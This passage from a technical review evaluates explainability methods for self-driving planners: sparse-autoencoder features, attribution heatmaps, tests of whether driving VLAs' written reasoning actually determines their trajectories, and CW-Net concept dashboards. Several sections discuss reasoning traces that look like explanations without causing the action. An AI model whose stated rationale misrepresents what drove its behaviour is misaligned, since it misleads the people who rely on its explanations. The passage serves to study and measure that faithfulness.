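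Some of those errors would not be dangerous, because the tests are open-loop. A safe plan counts as an error if it differs from what the human driver did, and a plan that pulls out in front of another car counts as a collision even if the other driver would have braked. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) describes a closed-loop test, in which the planner's actions affect what happens next. Its attributions measure how strongly each driving rule influences the plan, and the researchers compare them with the risk later in the same simulated drive. Yang and colleagues' statistics would need a similar test before anyone could trust them to predict real collisions.

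### Splitting a planner's representation into features

Even a correct alarm doesn't show an engineer what to change. Motzkus and Bernhard looked for faults inside the planner instead. Most of their experiments used GTRS, a planner introduced in *Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (2025). GTRS rates many candidate trajectories and selects the highest-rated one. It has a separate output, or head, for each aspect of driving, such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress.

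Just before these heads, GTRS represents each candidate trajectory and its surroundings as a vector of numbers, $x$. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate them. It approximates the vector as

$$x \approx Dz$$

where each column of $D$ is a feature and $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The autoencoder learns to make the error $\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2$ small while keeping only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and setting the rest to zero.

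Suppose $x$ has two numbers and there are three features: "car ahead" is $(1, 0)$, "yellow line" is $(0, 1)$ and "queue at a light" is $(1, 1)$. If $x$ is $(3, 3)$ and only one feature may be active, the autoencoder represents the scene as "queue at a light" with a strength of 3. Without that limit, it could equally well use the other two features, each with a strength of 3. The limit encourages the network to learn features that each describe a common situation, although people may not understand them.

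Motzkus and Bernhard chose an autoencoder with 256 features, up to 64 of which can be active at once, and it reproduced 99.5% of the variance in $x$. They rejected larger versions partly because these spread information about the car's speed and acceleration over more features, and partly because a larger autoencoder might memorise individual scenarios. But they also give 256 as a suitable length for $x$, so the autoencoder may have no more features than $x$ has numbers. Sparse autoencoders normally have more features than their input has numbers, because networks are thought to mix features together when they have learned more features than they have numbers to represent them.

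To find out what a feature represents, the researchers looked at the scenes in which it was most active. Several features responded to a car ahead but differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type or colour.

### From features to driving scores

Motzkus and Bernhard then measured how much each feature influences each head. Let $f_h(z)$ be the output of head $h$, $z_i$ the activity of feature $i$ and $\bar{z}_i$ its average over the dataset. Attribution patching estimates the effect of returning the feature to its average, and activation patching measures the effect by doing it:

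$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h(z)}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i), \qquad I_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big| f_h(z) - f_h\big(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)}\big) \big|\Big]$$

Suppose a "car ahead" feature has an activity of 4 and an average of 1, and the progress head scores a trajectory 0.5. If the gradient is -0.1, attribution patching estimates the feature's effect as $-0.1 \times (4 - 1) = -0.3$. Setting the feature to 1 and running the head again might raise the score only to 0.7, which would make the true effect -0.2. The estimate was too large because the gradient is only accurate for tiny changes in the feature's activity.

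Attribution patching is fast because one backward pass covers all the features, so Motzkus and Bernhard used it to select candidates for the exact test. But gradients can be close to zero when a head's score is saturated, so this shortcut could exclude an important feature.

The "car ahead" features influenced every head, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the planner has learned a correlation, since a car close ahead often means a junction. Relying on this correlation could be a problem at a red light with no queue. The features had much more influence on the collision heads for trajectories that would hit the car ahead, as they should in a working planner.

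Motzkus and Bernhard also noticed that some heads are difficult to explain because of what they predict. The traffic-light head gives its highest score when there is no traffic light, so a high score may reflect the absence of anything relevant. Attribution methods work best when they have something to highlight. The researchers therefore suggest that future planners should predict violations, so that a red light would produce a high score that an attribution method could trace.

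### Tracing a feature to the image

Motzkus and Bernhard show which part of the image a feature responds to by passing the score of the selected trajectory backwards through the network. Each layer divides the score among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. At the autoencoder, the method sets the shares of all features but one to zero, then continues back to the pixels to produce a heatmap for that feature.

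In one scene, two features highlighted the car ahead at two different moments. GTRS receives both moments side by side in a single image. Another feature, which responds to yellow markings at left turns, was highly active but counted against the selected trajectory because that trajectory went straight. A feature's activation therefore shows that the planner has detected something, while its attribution shows whether that counted for or against the plan.

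The heatmaps are weaker evidence than the patching results. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that the structure of GTRS tends to produce high attribution in the middle of the image, which may hide the real signal, and that features for lighting or weather have no particular location to highlight. They don't report a deletion test. In a simpler experiment with a clearer result, they removed the rear camera's image from iPad, the study's second planner, and none of its features changed. That planner apparently ignores what is behind the car, which matters when it changes lanes.

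### Suppressing three features

Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads. Features 59 and 71 correlated closely with it and also had strong effects. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and tested the planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving recordings. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Metric | All features | Three suppressed | Change |
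|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (EPDMS) | 0.496 | 0.593 | +0.096 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 | +0.130 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 | +0.070 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 | +0.066 |
| No at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 | +0.054 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.9987 | 0.9989 | +0.0002 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 | -0.100 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, so the improvement over the original planner was 0.069. The planner needed no retraining.

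The price was a 16% fall in progress. *SimWAM* (2026) gives the formula for the overall score, which shows why the trade paid off:

$$\mathrm{EPDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \cdot \mathrm{DAC} \cdot \mathrm{DDC} \cdot \mathrm{TLC} \cdot \frac{5\,\mathrm{EP} + 5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{LK} + 2\,\mathrm{HC} + 2\,\mathrm{EC}}{16}$$

The four factors in front of the fraction measure collisions, drivable area, direction and traffic lights. The fraction averages progress (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort (HC and EC). A trajectory that makes full progress but leaves the road scores 0, while one that makes half the progress and is otherwise perfect scores $13.5/16 = 0.84$. Any change that makes the planner more cautious could therefore raise its score, whether or not it removes a fault. Giving progress less weight when GTRS selects a trajectory might have a similar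 effect, and would be a useful comparison.

Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the three features represent. They describe feature 177 as potentially malicious because it lowers several scores, but a feature that recognises danger should lower scores too. The higher test results suggest that suppressing these features helped overall, but they don't show that the planner had learned a particular wrong rule. An engineer would need to know that to judge whether the repair might make the planner worse in other situations.

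They also don't say which scenes they used to choose the features. If these included the test scenes, the improvement may be partly specific to those scenes. Choosing the features on a separate set of scenes would remove this doubt.

Another missing control is suppressing three features at random. This matters because the score seems to be sensitive to small disturbances. Passing the planner's representation through a larger autoencoder, with 1,024 features and none suppressed, gave a score of 0.552. That is 0.028 better than the original planner, or 40% of the repaired version's improvement.

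The original planner's score is also puzzling, because NAVSIM has two test sets and Motzkus and Bernhard don't specify which one they used. According to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), Navtest has 12,146 scenes, while Navhard has 450 original scenes and 5,462 continuations. *ResAD* (2025) reports an overall score of 0.640 on Navtest for a simple network that receives the car's own status but no images. If Motzkus and Bernhard used Navtest, both their original and their repaired planner did worse than that network. If they used Navhard, their original planner beat the 0.453 that the developers of GTRS reported for their best single model. Either way, it isn't clear that the repair would help a well-tuned planner.

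Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, give another reason for caution. They trained sparse autoencoders on a single-camera planner, then edited its images by turning green lights red or adding stop signs or pedestrians. They noted which features responded to each edit and amplified those features to see whether the planner braked. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. Knowing what activates a feature is therefore a poor guide to what changing it will do.

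Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to correct the planner's ratings of its candidate trajectories, which reduced trajectory error by 3.44%. The same correction network achieved 80% of that reduction when given the raw internal values instead, so most of the benefit didn't depend on finding interpretable features.

### Heatmaps without a test

Both 2026 studies have gaps, but they make claims that a measurement could contradict. Many engineers use attribution more informally. *TuringPAI* (2026), a November report from the carmaker XPeng, describes a driving model the company plans to install in its vehicles. To make the model fast enough, the engineers compress the images from its seven cameras into fewer tokens. They used integrated gradients to check whether the compressed version still bases its trajectory on the important parts of the scene, and they show the heatmaps for seven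 scenes.

The heatmaps of the compressed and uncompressed versions highlighted similar objects, such as the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian near a crossing. The compressed version's heatmaps were often more concentrated around these objects, with less attribution on buildings and sky. XPeng's engineers call this analysis qualitative and rely on other tests to show that compression preserves performance, including a comparison of trajectory errors, which were within 1.2% of the uncompressed version's.

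The heatmaps are a reasonable way to spot an obvious problem, such as a model that has stopped responding to one camera. They are much weaker evidence that the model uses the right objects, because the engineers report no deletion test and no comparison with a randomised network. In a night scene, for example, both versions gave little attribution to the dark surroundings. But dark areas barely differ from a black baseline, so if the engineers used one, those areas would score close to zero even if the model relied on them.

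XPeng's engineers associate the more concentrated heatmaps with key objects and weaker responses to the background, which sounds like an improvement, but Yang and colleagues would expect concentrated attribution to be a sign of risk. Hiding the highlighted objects and measuring how far each version's trajectory moves would show whether the compressed model depends on them more.

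## When the model names the object itself: testing the reasoning of driving VLAs

With a heatmap, the viewer has to work out which object mattered, whereas a VLA often names one. Before it outputs a trajectory, it may write that it is stopping to yield to a pedestrian in the crosswalk. This reasoning trace is easy to read and needs no extra runs of the model, but it may not be faithful to how the model chose the trajectory.

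Accepting the sentence as an explanation means accepting two separate claims. The first is that the trajectory depends on the text, so a different sentence would have led to a different trajectory. The second is that the pedestrian caused the car's behavior, so the car would have driven on if nobody had been there.

Either claim can be true without the other. A model might mistake painted stripes for evidence of a pedestrian, write "pedestrian", and stop because of that text. Its trajectory depends on the text, but the text names the wrong cause. Another model might correctly write "pedestrian" but stop for the pedestrian through connections that bypass the text, so editing the text would not change its trajectory.

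Song and colleagues (2025) proposed the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis, which holds that a model's written reasoning is a by-product and does not help produce the plan. They had trained driving models with and without reasoning, camera images and the written information in the prompt. Planning stayed strong without reasoning or images but got worse without the written information. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out that this compares different models. A model trained without reasoning may learn to plan in some other way, so the comparison reveals little about whether a model that writes a reasoning trace uses it. They therefore edited the reasoning text in trained models.

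### Editing the text while the scene stays the same

Manalu and colleagues tested four VLAs: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 (the model in the Counter-nuScenes study) and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. They let each model write its reasoning, then replaced or edited the text and had the model compute a trajectory from the altered text and the original images.

| Edit | What replaces the model's text | Example |
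|---|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing | An empty text |
| Filler | Meaningless tokens of the same length | Rows of full stops |
| Mistake | A rewrite with a different decision | Nudging left becomes nudging right |
| Negate | A fixed template that denies the decision | Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the path is clear |
| Swap | The decision from another scene | Slowing for speed bumps becomes accelerating to follow a car |

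A network may react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. To allow for this, the researchers also gave each model a paraphrase of its own text and subtracted the effect:

$$\Delta_T(s) = \mathcal{D}\big(a_T(s),\, a_{\mathrm{self}}(s)\big) - \mathcal{D}\big(a_{\mathrm{para}}(s),\, a_{\mathrm{self}}(s)\big)$$

Here $a_{\mathrm{self}}(s)$ is the trajectory in scene $s$ with the model's own text, $a_T(s)$ is the trajectory after edit $T$, $a_{\mathrm{para}}(s)$ is the trajectory after the paraphrase, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the average distance between corresponding waypoints. They then divided the result by the effect of blanking the cameras, which sets the scale for each model. For example, if an edit moves the trajectory by 0.9 m and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the edit has a net effect of 0.6 m. If blanking the cameras moves the trajectory by 3 m, that net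 effect is 20% of the camera effect.

The subtraction may understate the effect of meaning. Suppose the new wording alone shifts a waypoint 0.3 m forwards and the new meaning shifts it 0.4 m sideways. The total shift is 0.5 m, so subtracting 0.3 m leaves only 0.2 m of the 0.4 m caused by meaning. The control is still worth having. The researchers also used the same random seeds for both trajectories, which should remove much of the sampling noise that made the Counter-nuScenes rankings unstable.

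They ran AutoVLA and ORION on 799 scenes from DriveLM, which adds written annotations to nuScenes. They also ran AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models on 349 recorded events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset. The table gives each edit's mean net effect as a percentage of the camera effect.

| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate | Camera effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
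| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% | 2.37 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | -0.7% | 4.4% | 2.41 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA and ORION responded more to losing the text than to a change in its meaning. For ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than paraphrasing it. The large effects of deletion and filler don't show that these models use their reasoning, because empty or meaningless text may disturb a network just as a black patch in an image does.

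Alpamayo-1.5 shows the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, but all three edits that changed the decision in the text moved the trajectory. This resembles the crossing where either the light or the pedestrian is enough to stop the car. The images and the text normally support the same action, so the text's influence appears only when it contradicts the images. A researcher who tested only deletion would have wrongly concluded that the reasoning doesn't affect the trajectory.

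### How weak is a 20% effect?

Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and action are weakly coupled, since even the strongest of the edits that changed the decision had only 20% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Whether that is weak depends on how much the edit should have changed the trajectory. If a model followed an edit perfectly by moving from half a metre left of its lane's centre to half a metre right, its trajectory would shift by at most 1 m, or 30% of the effect of blanking Alpamayo-1.5's cameras, so 20% would be a strong response to that edit.

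The mean net effect of the "negate" edit on Alpamayo-1.5 was 0.6 m, which would be very weak for a decision to stop. Suppose a car travelling at 5 m/s plans to stop within two seconds, and the text is edited so that the car should keep going. Following the edit fully would shift the trajectory by about 11.5 m on average over Alpamayo's 6.4-second planning period. The 0.6 m mean could come from a slight shift in every scene, or from full compliance in one scene out of 20 and no response in the others, and an engineer would want to know which.

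Distance also doesn't show whether the car moved in the direction the new text called for. Manalu and colleagues could have reported how often the new trajectory matched the new text, because they already had software to classify each decision as left, right, stop and so on.

A planner that responds weakly to the text may still be driving correctly. If the road is clear according to the text but the camera shows a pedestrian, a safe planner should ignore the text. But then the text can't be the reason for what the planner does, and nobody should present it as one.

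### Removing the object that the model named

The text edits change the model's decision, so they can't show whether the object it named was a real cause. Replacing "pedestrian" with "cyclist" in a decision to stop wouldn't help either, because the car should stop for both. To test the object's effect, a researcher has to remove it from the images.

Manalu and colleagues removed 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA. They outlined each object in every camera view and frame where it appeared, corrected the outlines by hand, and filled the gaps with ObjectClear, an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections. Each model then generated new text and a new trajectory. This method removes objects better than the one in Counter-nuScenes, which gave the model a single altered still.

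None of the new texts implied that the removed object was still present, but in some cases the trajectory did not match the new text. Alpamayo-1.5 had originally generated text about nudging right because of a stopped truck on the left. With the truck removed, the text changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed nearly the same.

The paper doesn't report how often the text and the trajectory changed together, or how far the trajectories moved on average. This is the most important missing result, because a change in the text alone is weak evidence. Software that only captions images would also stop mentioning a truck that was no longer there. Removing the truck would show that it had influenced the trajectory only if the trajectory changed, and changed more than it did when an object of similar size that the model hadn't named was removed.

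### Whether the car goes where the text points

The researchers also compared the original texts with the original trajectories. They selected scenes where the model had written that it would move left or right and checked which side the trajectory ended on.

| Model and dataset | Scenes in which the sides matched | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 92.6% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89.2% |
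| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 48.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 45.8% |

The Alpamayo models did no better than chance. Part of the reason may be that the measure uses only the end point of the trajectory. A car that nudges left around a barrier on a right-hand bend still ends up on the right, and on a straight road it may have returned to the middle of its lane by the end. Measuring the car's position relative to its lane as it passes the barrier would be fairer. AutoVLA's texts may more often describe full turns, where the end point is a good guide.

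AutoVLA's trajectories usually agreed with its texts but barely changed when the researchers edited the decision in the text. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories changed the most after such edits, though they agreed with the original texts only half the time. Agreement is therefore poor evidence that a trajectory depends on the text. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left would produce both a text about turning left and a left turn, even if the trajectory didn't depend on the text.

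### CausalDriveBench and the contradictory rationales

A month earlier, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had reached a stronger conclusion in *CausalDriveBench*, that the reasoning of current driving VLAs is "ornamental". In one test, they took a scene of a car accelerating through a green light and replaced the model's text with five rationales that contradicted one another. One warned of a pedestrian near the crosswalk, another said the light had turned red and called for emergency braking, and the others called for fast acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the trajectory depends on the text, the five rationales should produce different trajectories.

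The researchers tried this with the camera images, the car's motion history, both or neither available to the model:

| Available besides the text | OpenREAD | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Images and motion history | No effect | No effect |
| Images only | No effect | No effect |
| Motion history only | Some effect | No effect |
| Neither | Clear effect | No effect |

In Chembu and colleagues' results, OpenREAD responded to the text once the images were removed, even with its motion history intact. Their statement that the trajectories were nearly identical whenever images or motion history were available is therefore too broad. OpenREAD seems to use the text as a backup that the images normally override.

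Both studies tested Alpamayo-1.5, but they obtained different results:

| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 for Alpamayo-1.5 | 1 |
| Driving VLAs | 4 | 2 |
| New text | Edits to the model's own text | Five contradictory rationales |
| Control for wording | Paraphrase | None |
| Result | Average displacement in metres | Description of plotted trajectories |
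| Effect on Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.48 to 0.64 m more than a paraphrase | None in any setting |

The difference may be smaller than it looks. A shift of 0.6 m is easy to miss on a plot of a trajectory tens of metres long, and a single scene could easily be one where the text has no influence. Alpamayo-1.5 also ran on nuScenes recordings, whereas Manalu and colleagues used the dataset that matches its normal input format.

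The new text had no effect even when the model had neither images nor motion history, which is suspicious. A model that uses its text at all should respond to it when it has almost no other input, as OpenREAD did. The new text may never have reached the part of Alpamayo that produces the trajectory. Manalu and colleagues checked their software by feeding each model its own unedited text through the same route, but Chembu and colleagues describe no such check. Manalu and colleagues also changed Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories by editing its text, so the claim that the model never uses its rationale is too strong. Both studies support the narrower claim that the images matter far more than the rationale.

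### Questions about causes

The rationale experiment is a small part of CausalDriveBench, which mainly tests whether models can identify what matters in a scene. The benchmark contains 7,285 questions about nuScenes recordings and sorts objects into three groups. An object is active if removing it over the past two seconds would have changed the car's speed, acceleration or heading. It is dormant if it has no effect yet but could soon have one, such as a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. Everything else is a distractor. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the labels and people reviewed them, making corrections in 46% of the scenes.

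An object counts as "active" if removing it alone would have changed what the recorded car did. This definition misses redundant causes, such as the light and the pedestrian at the crossing, because removing either one leaves the other to produce the same behavior. The reviewers may have marked both as active anyway, but the definition doesn't support doing so.

The best of 13 models, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Alpamayo-1.5, whose language model comes from the same family, scored 36.9%. Some low scores may reflect trouble with the answer format, because the researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong. They attribute ORION's score of zero on the multiple-choice questions to this formatting trouble.

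Like agreement with the HOIST labels, these scores don't show what a model's own trajectory depended on. A model might correctly answer that the parked van is irrelevant and still swerve because of it.

To connect the answers to driving, the researchers also described a change, such as a pedestrian stepping onto the crosswalk, and asked each model for an answer and a new trajectory. Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory stayed essentially the same in 34% of cases and ORION's in 98.7%. Only 16.8% of Alpamayo-1.5's trajectories changed substantially in the right direction. This test has the same problem as the false texts. The cameras still showed an empty crosswalk, so a planner that gives camera input priority over a written claim will fail.

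### Two meanings of faithfulness

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, July 2026), from a group that includes an NVIDIA researcher, distinguishes two standards that help make sense of these results. Behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can check from the outputs, requires that the text fit the scene, that its steps follow from one another, and that the trajectory carry out the stated decision. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the text produce the trajectory, so if someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car has to turn right.

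They divide the reasoning into a scene description $z_1$, a justification $z_2$ and a decision $z_3$, which lie between the observation $o$ and the trajectory $a$. A mechanistically faithful model would satisfy

$$p(a, z \mid o) = p(z_1 \mid o)\, p(z_2 \mid z_1)\, p(z_3 \mid z_2)\, p(a \mid z_3)$$

so that each step depends only on the one before. Behavioural faithfulness replaces this with a set of checks:

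$$\mathcal{F} = \prod_{(u,v)} R(u,v)$$

where $R(u,v)$ is 1 if two parts are consistent and 0 if they are not. The product covers five pairs, including the scene and its description, and the decision and the trajectory. A single inconsistency makes $\mathcal{F}$ zero.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a mechanistically faithful model would pass every check, provided the checks are perfect. Passing them doesn't prove mechanistic faithfulness, because a model could work out its trajectory separately and write text to match. AutoVLA may be an example, since its stated direction usually matched its trajectory, but new decisions in the text had little effect on the trajectory.

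The mechanistic standard is too strict for a real planner. Taken literally, it would require the planner to compute the trajectory only from a decision such as "yield, keep lane", without access to the images. The planner would have the instruction to yield but not the cyclist's position. A more reasonable requirement is that the text determine the choice of manoeuvre while the images supply the positions and distances. Researchers could test this by editing the text and recording how often the manoeuvre changes.

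### NVIDIA's attempts to tie Alpamayo's actions to its text

In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by NVIDIA staff, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that the main weakness of reasoning in language is its weak connection to action. They warn that a text may look like reasoning even when a separate part of the model produced the action.

According to Chembu and colleagues, NVIDIA rewards Alpamayo during reinforcement learning for good reasoning, for a trajectory consistent with that reasoning, and for a trajectory that is accurate, smooth and free of collisions. NVIDIA's own tests found that rewarding good reasoning alone made the trajectories worse, and that adding the consistency reward prevented this. That is a sensible reason to use the consistency reward, but the reward encourages agreement between the reasoning and the trajectory without testing whether changing the text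 changes the trajectory.

The results from Manalu and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that reinforcement learning helped. They describe Alpamayo-R1 as the version without this training and Alpamayo 1.5 as the version with it. From the first to the second, the effect of swapped decisions rose from 2.2% to 14.5%, and that of negated decisions rose from 3.1% to 18.3%. They write that the models differ only in this training, but NVIDIA lists a newer language model for Alpamayo 1.5, so the improvement may have another cause. Their direction test shows no improvement in agreement, which is odd for a model that NVIDIA rewarded for agreement and is another reason to doubt the end-point measure.

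Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo on 200 samples before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the reasoning texts from the two versions differed and whether each fitted the scene. The trajectories often became more accurate even when the text was no better, and sometimes when it was worse, so a better driving score is no evidence of better reasoning.

Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward ties the text to familiar driving patterns, which would explain why Alpamayo-1.5 scored 33.7 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason-2 on their questions. OpenREAD, whose training rewards correct answers separately from driving, scored only 2.3 points below its own starting model. Their explanation is a plausible guess based on comparing three models that differ in many other ways, as the researchers acknowledge.

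### Rewarding consistency directly

Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model, Pinocchio, to run the five consistency checks, and used its outputs as a reward for a driving VLA. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro label the training examples after confirming that its labels matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check. The table gives results for about 20,000 driving scenes in Germany, while the training scenes came from the United States.

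| Training after imitation | Trajectory error | Passed all five checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.12 m | 27.7% |
| Reward for accurate trajectories | 4.17 m | 43.4% |
| Reward for reasoning like an expert's | 4.28 m | 57.5% |
| Pinocchio's reward and accurate trajectories | 4.32 m | 61.4% |

Pinocchio's reward made the outputs more consistent but slightly less accurate, so the gain in consistency doesn't simply reflect a better driving score. However, Gemini both provided the labels Pinocchio learned from and judged the final results, which gives Pinocchio an advantage over the other methods.

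The researchers also used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming vehicles to 66 images. After training with Pinocchio, the model responded properly in its text in 18.2% of cases and in its trajectory in 31.8%. It did both, for matching reasons, in 7.6%, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, which the paper describes as a 1.6-fold improvement. If the text and trajectory were independent, both would be right in $0.182 \times 0.318 = 5.8\%$ of cases, or about four scenes, so five is too close to chance to show that the two were connected.

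None of these tests involves editing the reasoning text and checking whether the trajectory changes accordingly. Foutter and colleagues therefore showed an improvement only in behavioural faithfulness, and they acknowledge that the model could still compute its actions without using the reasoning.

### Replacing sentences with driving commands

*XCoT-VLA* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026), from XPeng, replaces sentences of reasoning with two to six tokens from a fixed vocabulary of driving intentions. For a right turn near a pedestrian, the model might output "prepare for a right turn", "decelerate" and "yield to a hazard". The reasoning stage took at most 66 milliseconds on an H100 processor, compared with 279 to 307 for a long text, which keeps it within the 83 milliseconds available for each planning step.

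The trajectories also became more accurate. In lane-change scenes, the average sideways error after six seconds was 1.62 m without reasoning, 0.77 m with long texts and 0.65 m with the new tokens. These open-loop results show that training with the tokens helps the model predict what the human driver did.

There is some reason to expect a closer connection between the tokens and the trajectory. XPeng's engineers derive the training tokens partly from the path the car then took, and they give the trajectory generator the correct tokens during training. The tokens therefore contain information about the correct path, and using them can reduce the generator's training error. But the generator can also use the camera images directly, and the engineers report no test of what happens when the tokens change. A simple test would be to replace "hold for a red light" with "keep speed" and run the model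 again.

The tokens are also less informative about which object the car is responding to. "Yield to a hazard" doesn't distinguish the pedestrian at the corner from a cyclist coming up on the inside. Even if the trajectory followed the token, an engineer would still have to remove the pedestrian and the cyclist from the images separately to find out which one the car was yielding to.

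## Explanations for the people in the car: CW-Net and tests of trust

XPeng's trajectory generator can bypass its intention tokens by using the camera images directly. The Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, prevents this kind of bypass by giving the last stage of the planner only scores for named concepts, which are human-readable features such as "close to cyclist". A dashboard shows the scores to the person behind the wheel. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional developed the method. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it as a preprint, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026.

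### How CW-Net scores a trajectory

Motional's original planner receives a list of detected road users, together with a map and a route. It chooses a trajectory in three steps:

1. A generator proposes $k$ candidate trajectories, $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_k$.
2. One encoder turns the scene into a vector $h$, and a second encoder, $E$, combines $h$ with each candidate to give a vector $z_i$.
3. A final layer, $R$, turns each $z_i$ into a reward. The reward is higher the more the candidate resembles human driving, and the car follows the candidate with the highest reward.

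The researchers trained this planner on 80 hours of expert driving by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a scoring rule that would favour what the human drivers did. To build CW-Net, they replaced $R$ with two new layers. A concept classifier, $C$, turns $z_i$ into a list of concept scores, and a new reward layer, $R'$, turns those scores into a reward:

$$r'_i = R'\big(C(E(h, \tau_i))\big), \qquad \hat{\imath} = \arg\max_i r'_i$$

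The two layers were trained jointly. The classifier learned what each score should represent from labels for types of driving scenario, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the reward layer learned to prefer the candidate that the original planner had selected. The rest of the network kept its old weights.

The dashboard shows the selected trajectory's concept scores as percentages, which can mislead a viewer about why the car chose that trajectory over another. Suppose the car can either stop or drive on, and the reward is a weighted sum of two concept scores. "Approaching stopped vehicle" has a weight of 1 and scores 0.7 for both trajectories. "Close to another vehicle" has a weight of -4 and scores 0.3 for stopping and 0.6 for driving on. The rewards are $0.7 - 1.2 = -0.5$ for stopping and $0.7 - 2.4 = -1.7$ for driving on, so the car stops. The dashboard shows 70% for the stopped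 vehicle and 30% for closeness, but closeness accounts for the whole difference between the rewards because the stopped vehicle adds 0.7 to both. Showing the scores of the best rejected trajectory as well would make this clear.

### Same driving, unreliable labels

Kenny and colleagues compared the two planners in closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark. The original planner was competitive with the top entries in the nuPlan challenge, though somewhat weak at starting from a standstill. CW-Net scored within 1% of the original on every metric.

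The concept classifier performed much worse. On held-out data, its mean accuracy was 54%, its precision 23% and its recall 77%. If a concept with this precision and recall applied in 100 scenes, the classifier would report it correctly in 77 of them and wrongly in about 258 others. Some of these errors may come from rare concepts or incomplete labels, but a person watching the dashboard would still see many wrong explanations.

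The classifier may have improved since the preprint. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that training on 130 million examples allows CW-Net to identify concepts accurately, but it gives no accuracy figure.

### Three surprises on the test track

The researchers then installed CW-Net in a real autonomous car. An experienced safety driver sat behind the wheel, with a support engineer and a researcher also in the car. The tests in the preprint took place on a closed course or a private lot. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports that Motional also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas, and that the planner was an earlier experimental version with notable gaps.

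In the first case, the car kept stopping next to a traffic cone. The driver assumed the cone was the cause, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although no vehicle was there. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped at the same place. The concept score and speed also changed in nearly the same way as before, with distances of 1.12 and 1.6 between the two runs, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events.

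This is leave-one-out removal with a real object, and it shows convincingly that the cone was not necessary for the car to stop. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' other conclusion, that the planner was hallucinating a stopped vehicle. CW-Net computes each concept score from the scene and a candidate trajectory together. A trajectory that slows to a halt resembles how people drive behind stopped vehicles, so the stopped-vehicle score could be high partly because the car was about to stop. The researchers could check this by computing the same score for a candidate trajectory that doesn't stop.

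In the second case, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone with parked cars nearby. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the dashboard showed a high score for "close to another vehicle". After the driver manually moved the car farther from the parked cars, the score fell and the car set off again.

The driver's test supports the new explanation, but moving the ego vehicle may have changed its angle and its place in the lane as well as its distance from the parked cars. A change of angle alone altered PlanT 2.0's planned speed. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test. According to the preprint, this case used a variant of CW-Net's architecture, so the equations above may not describe it exactly.

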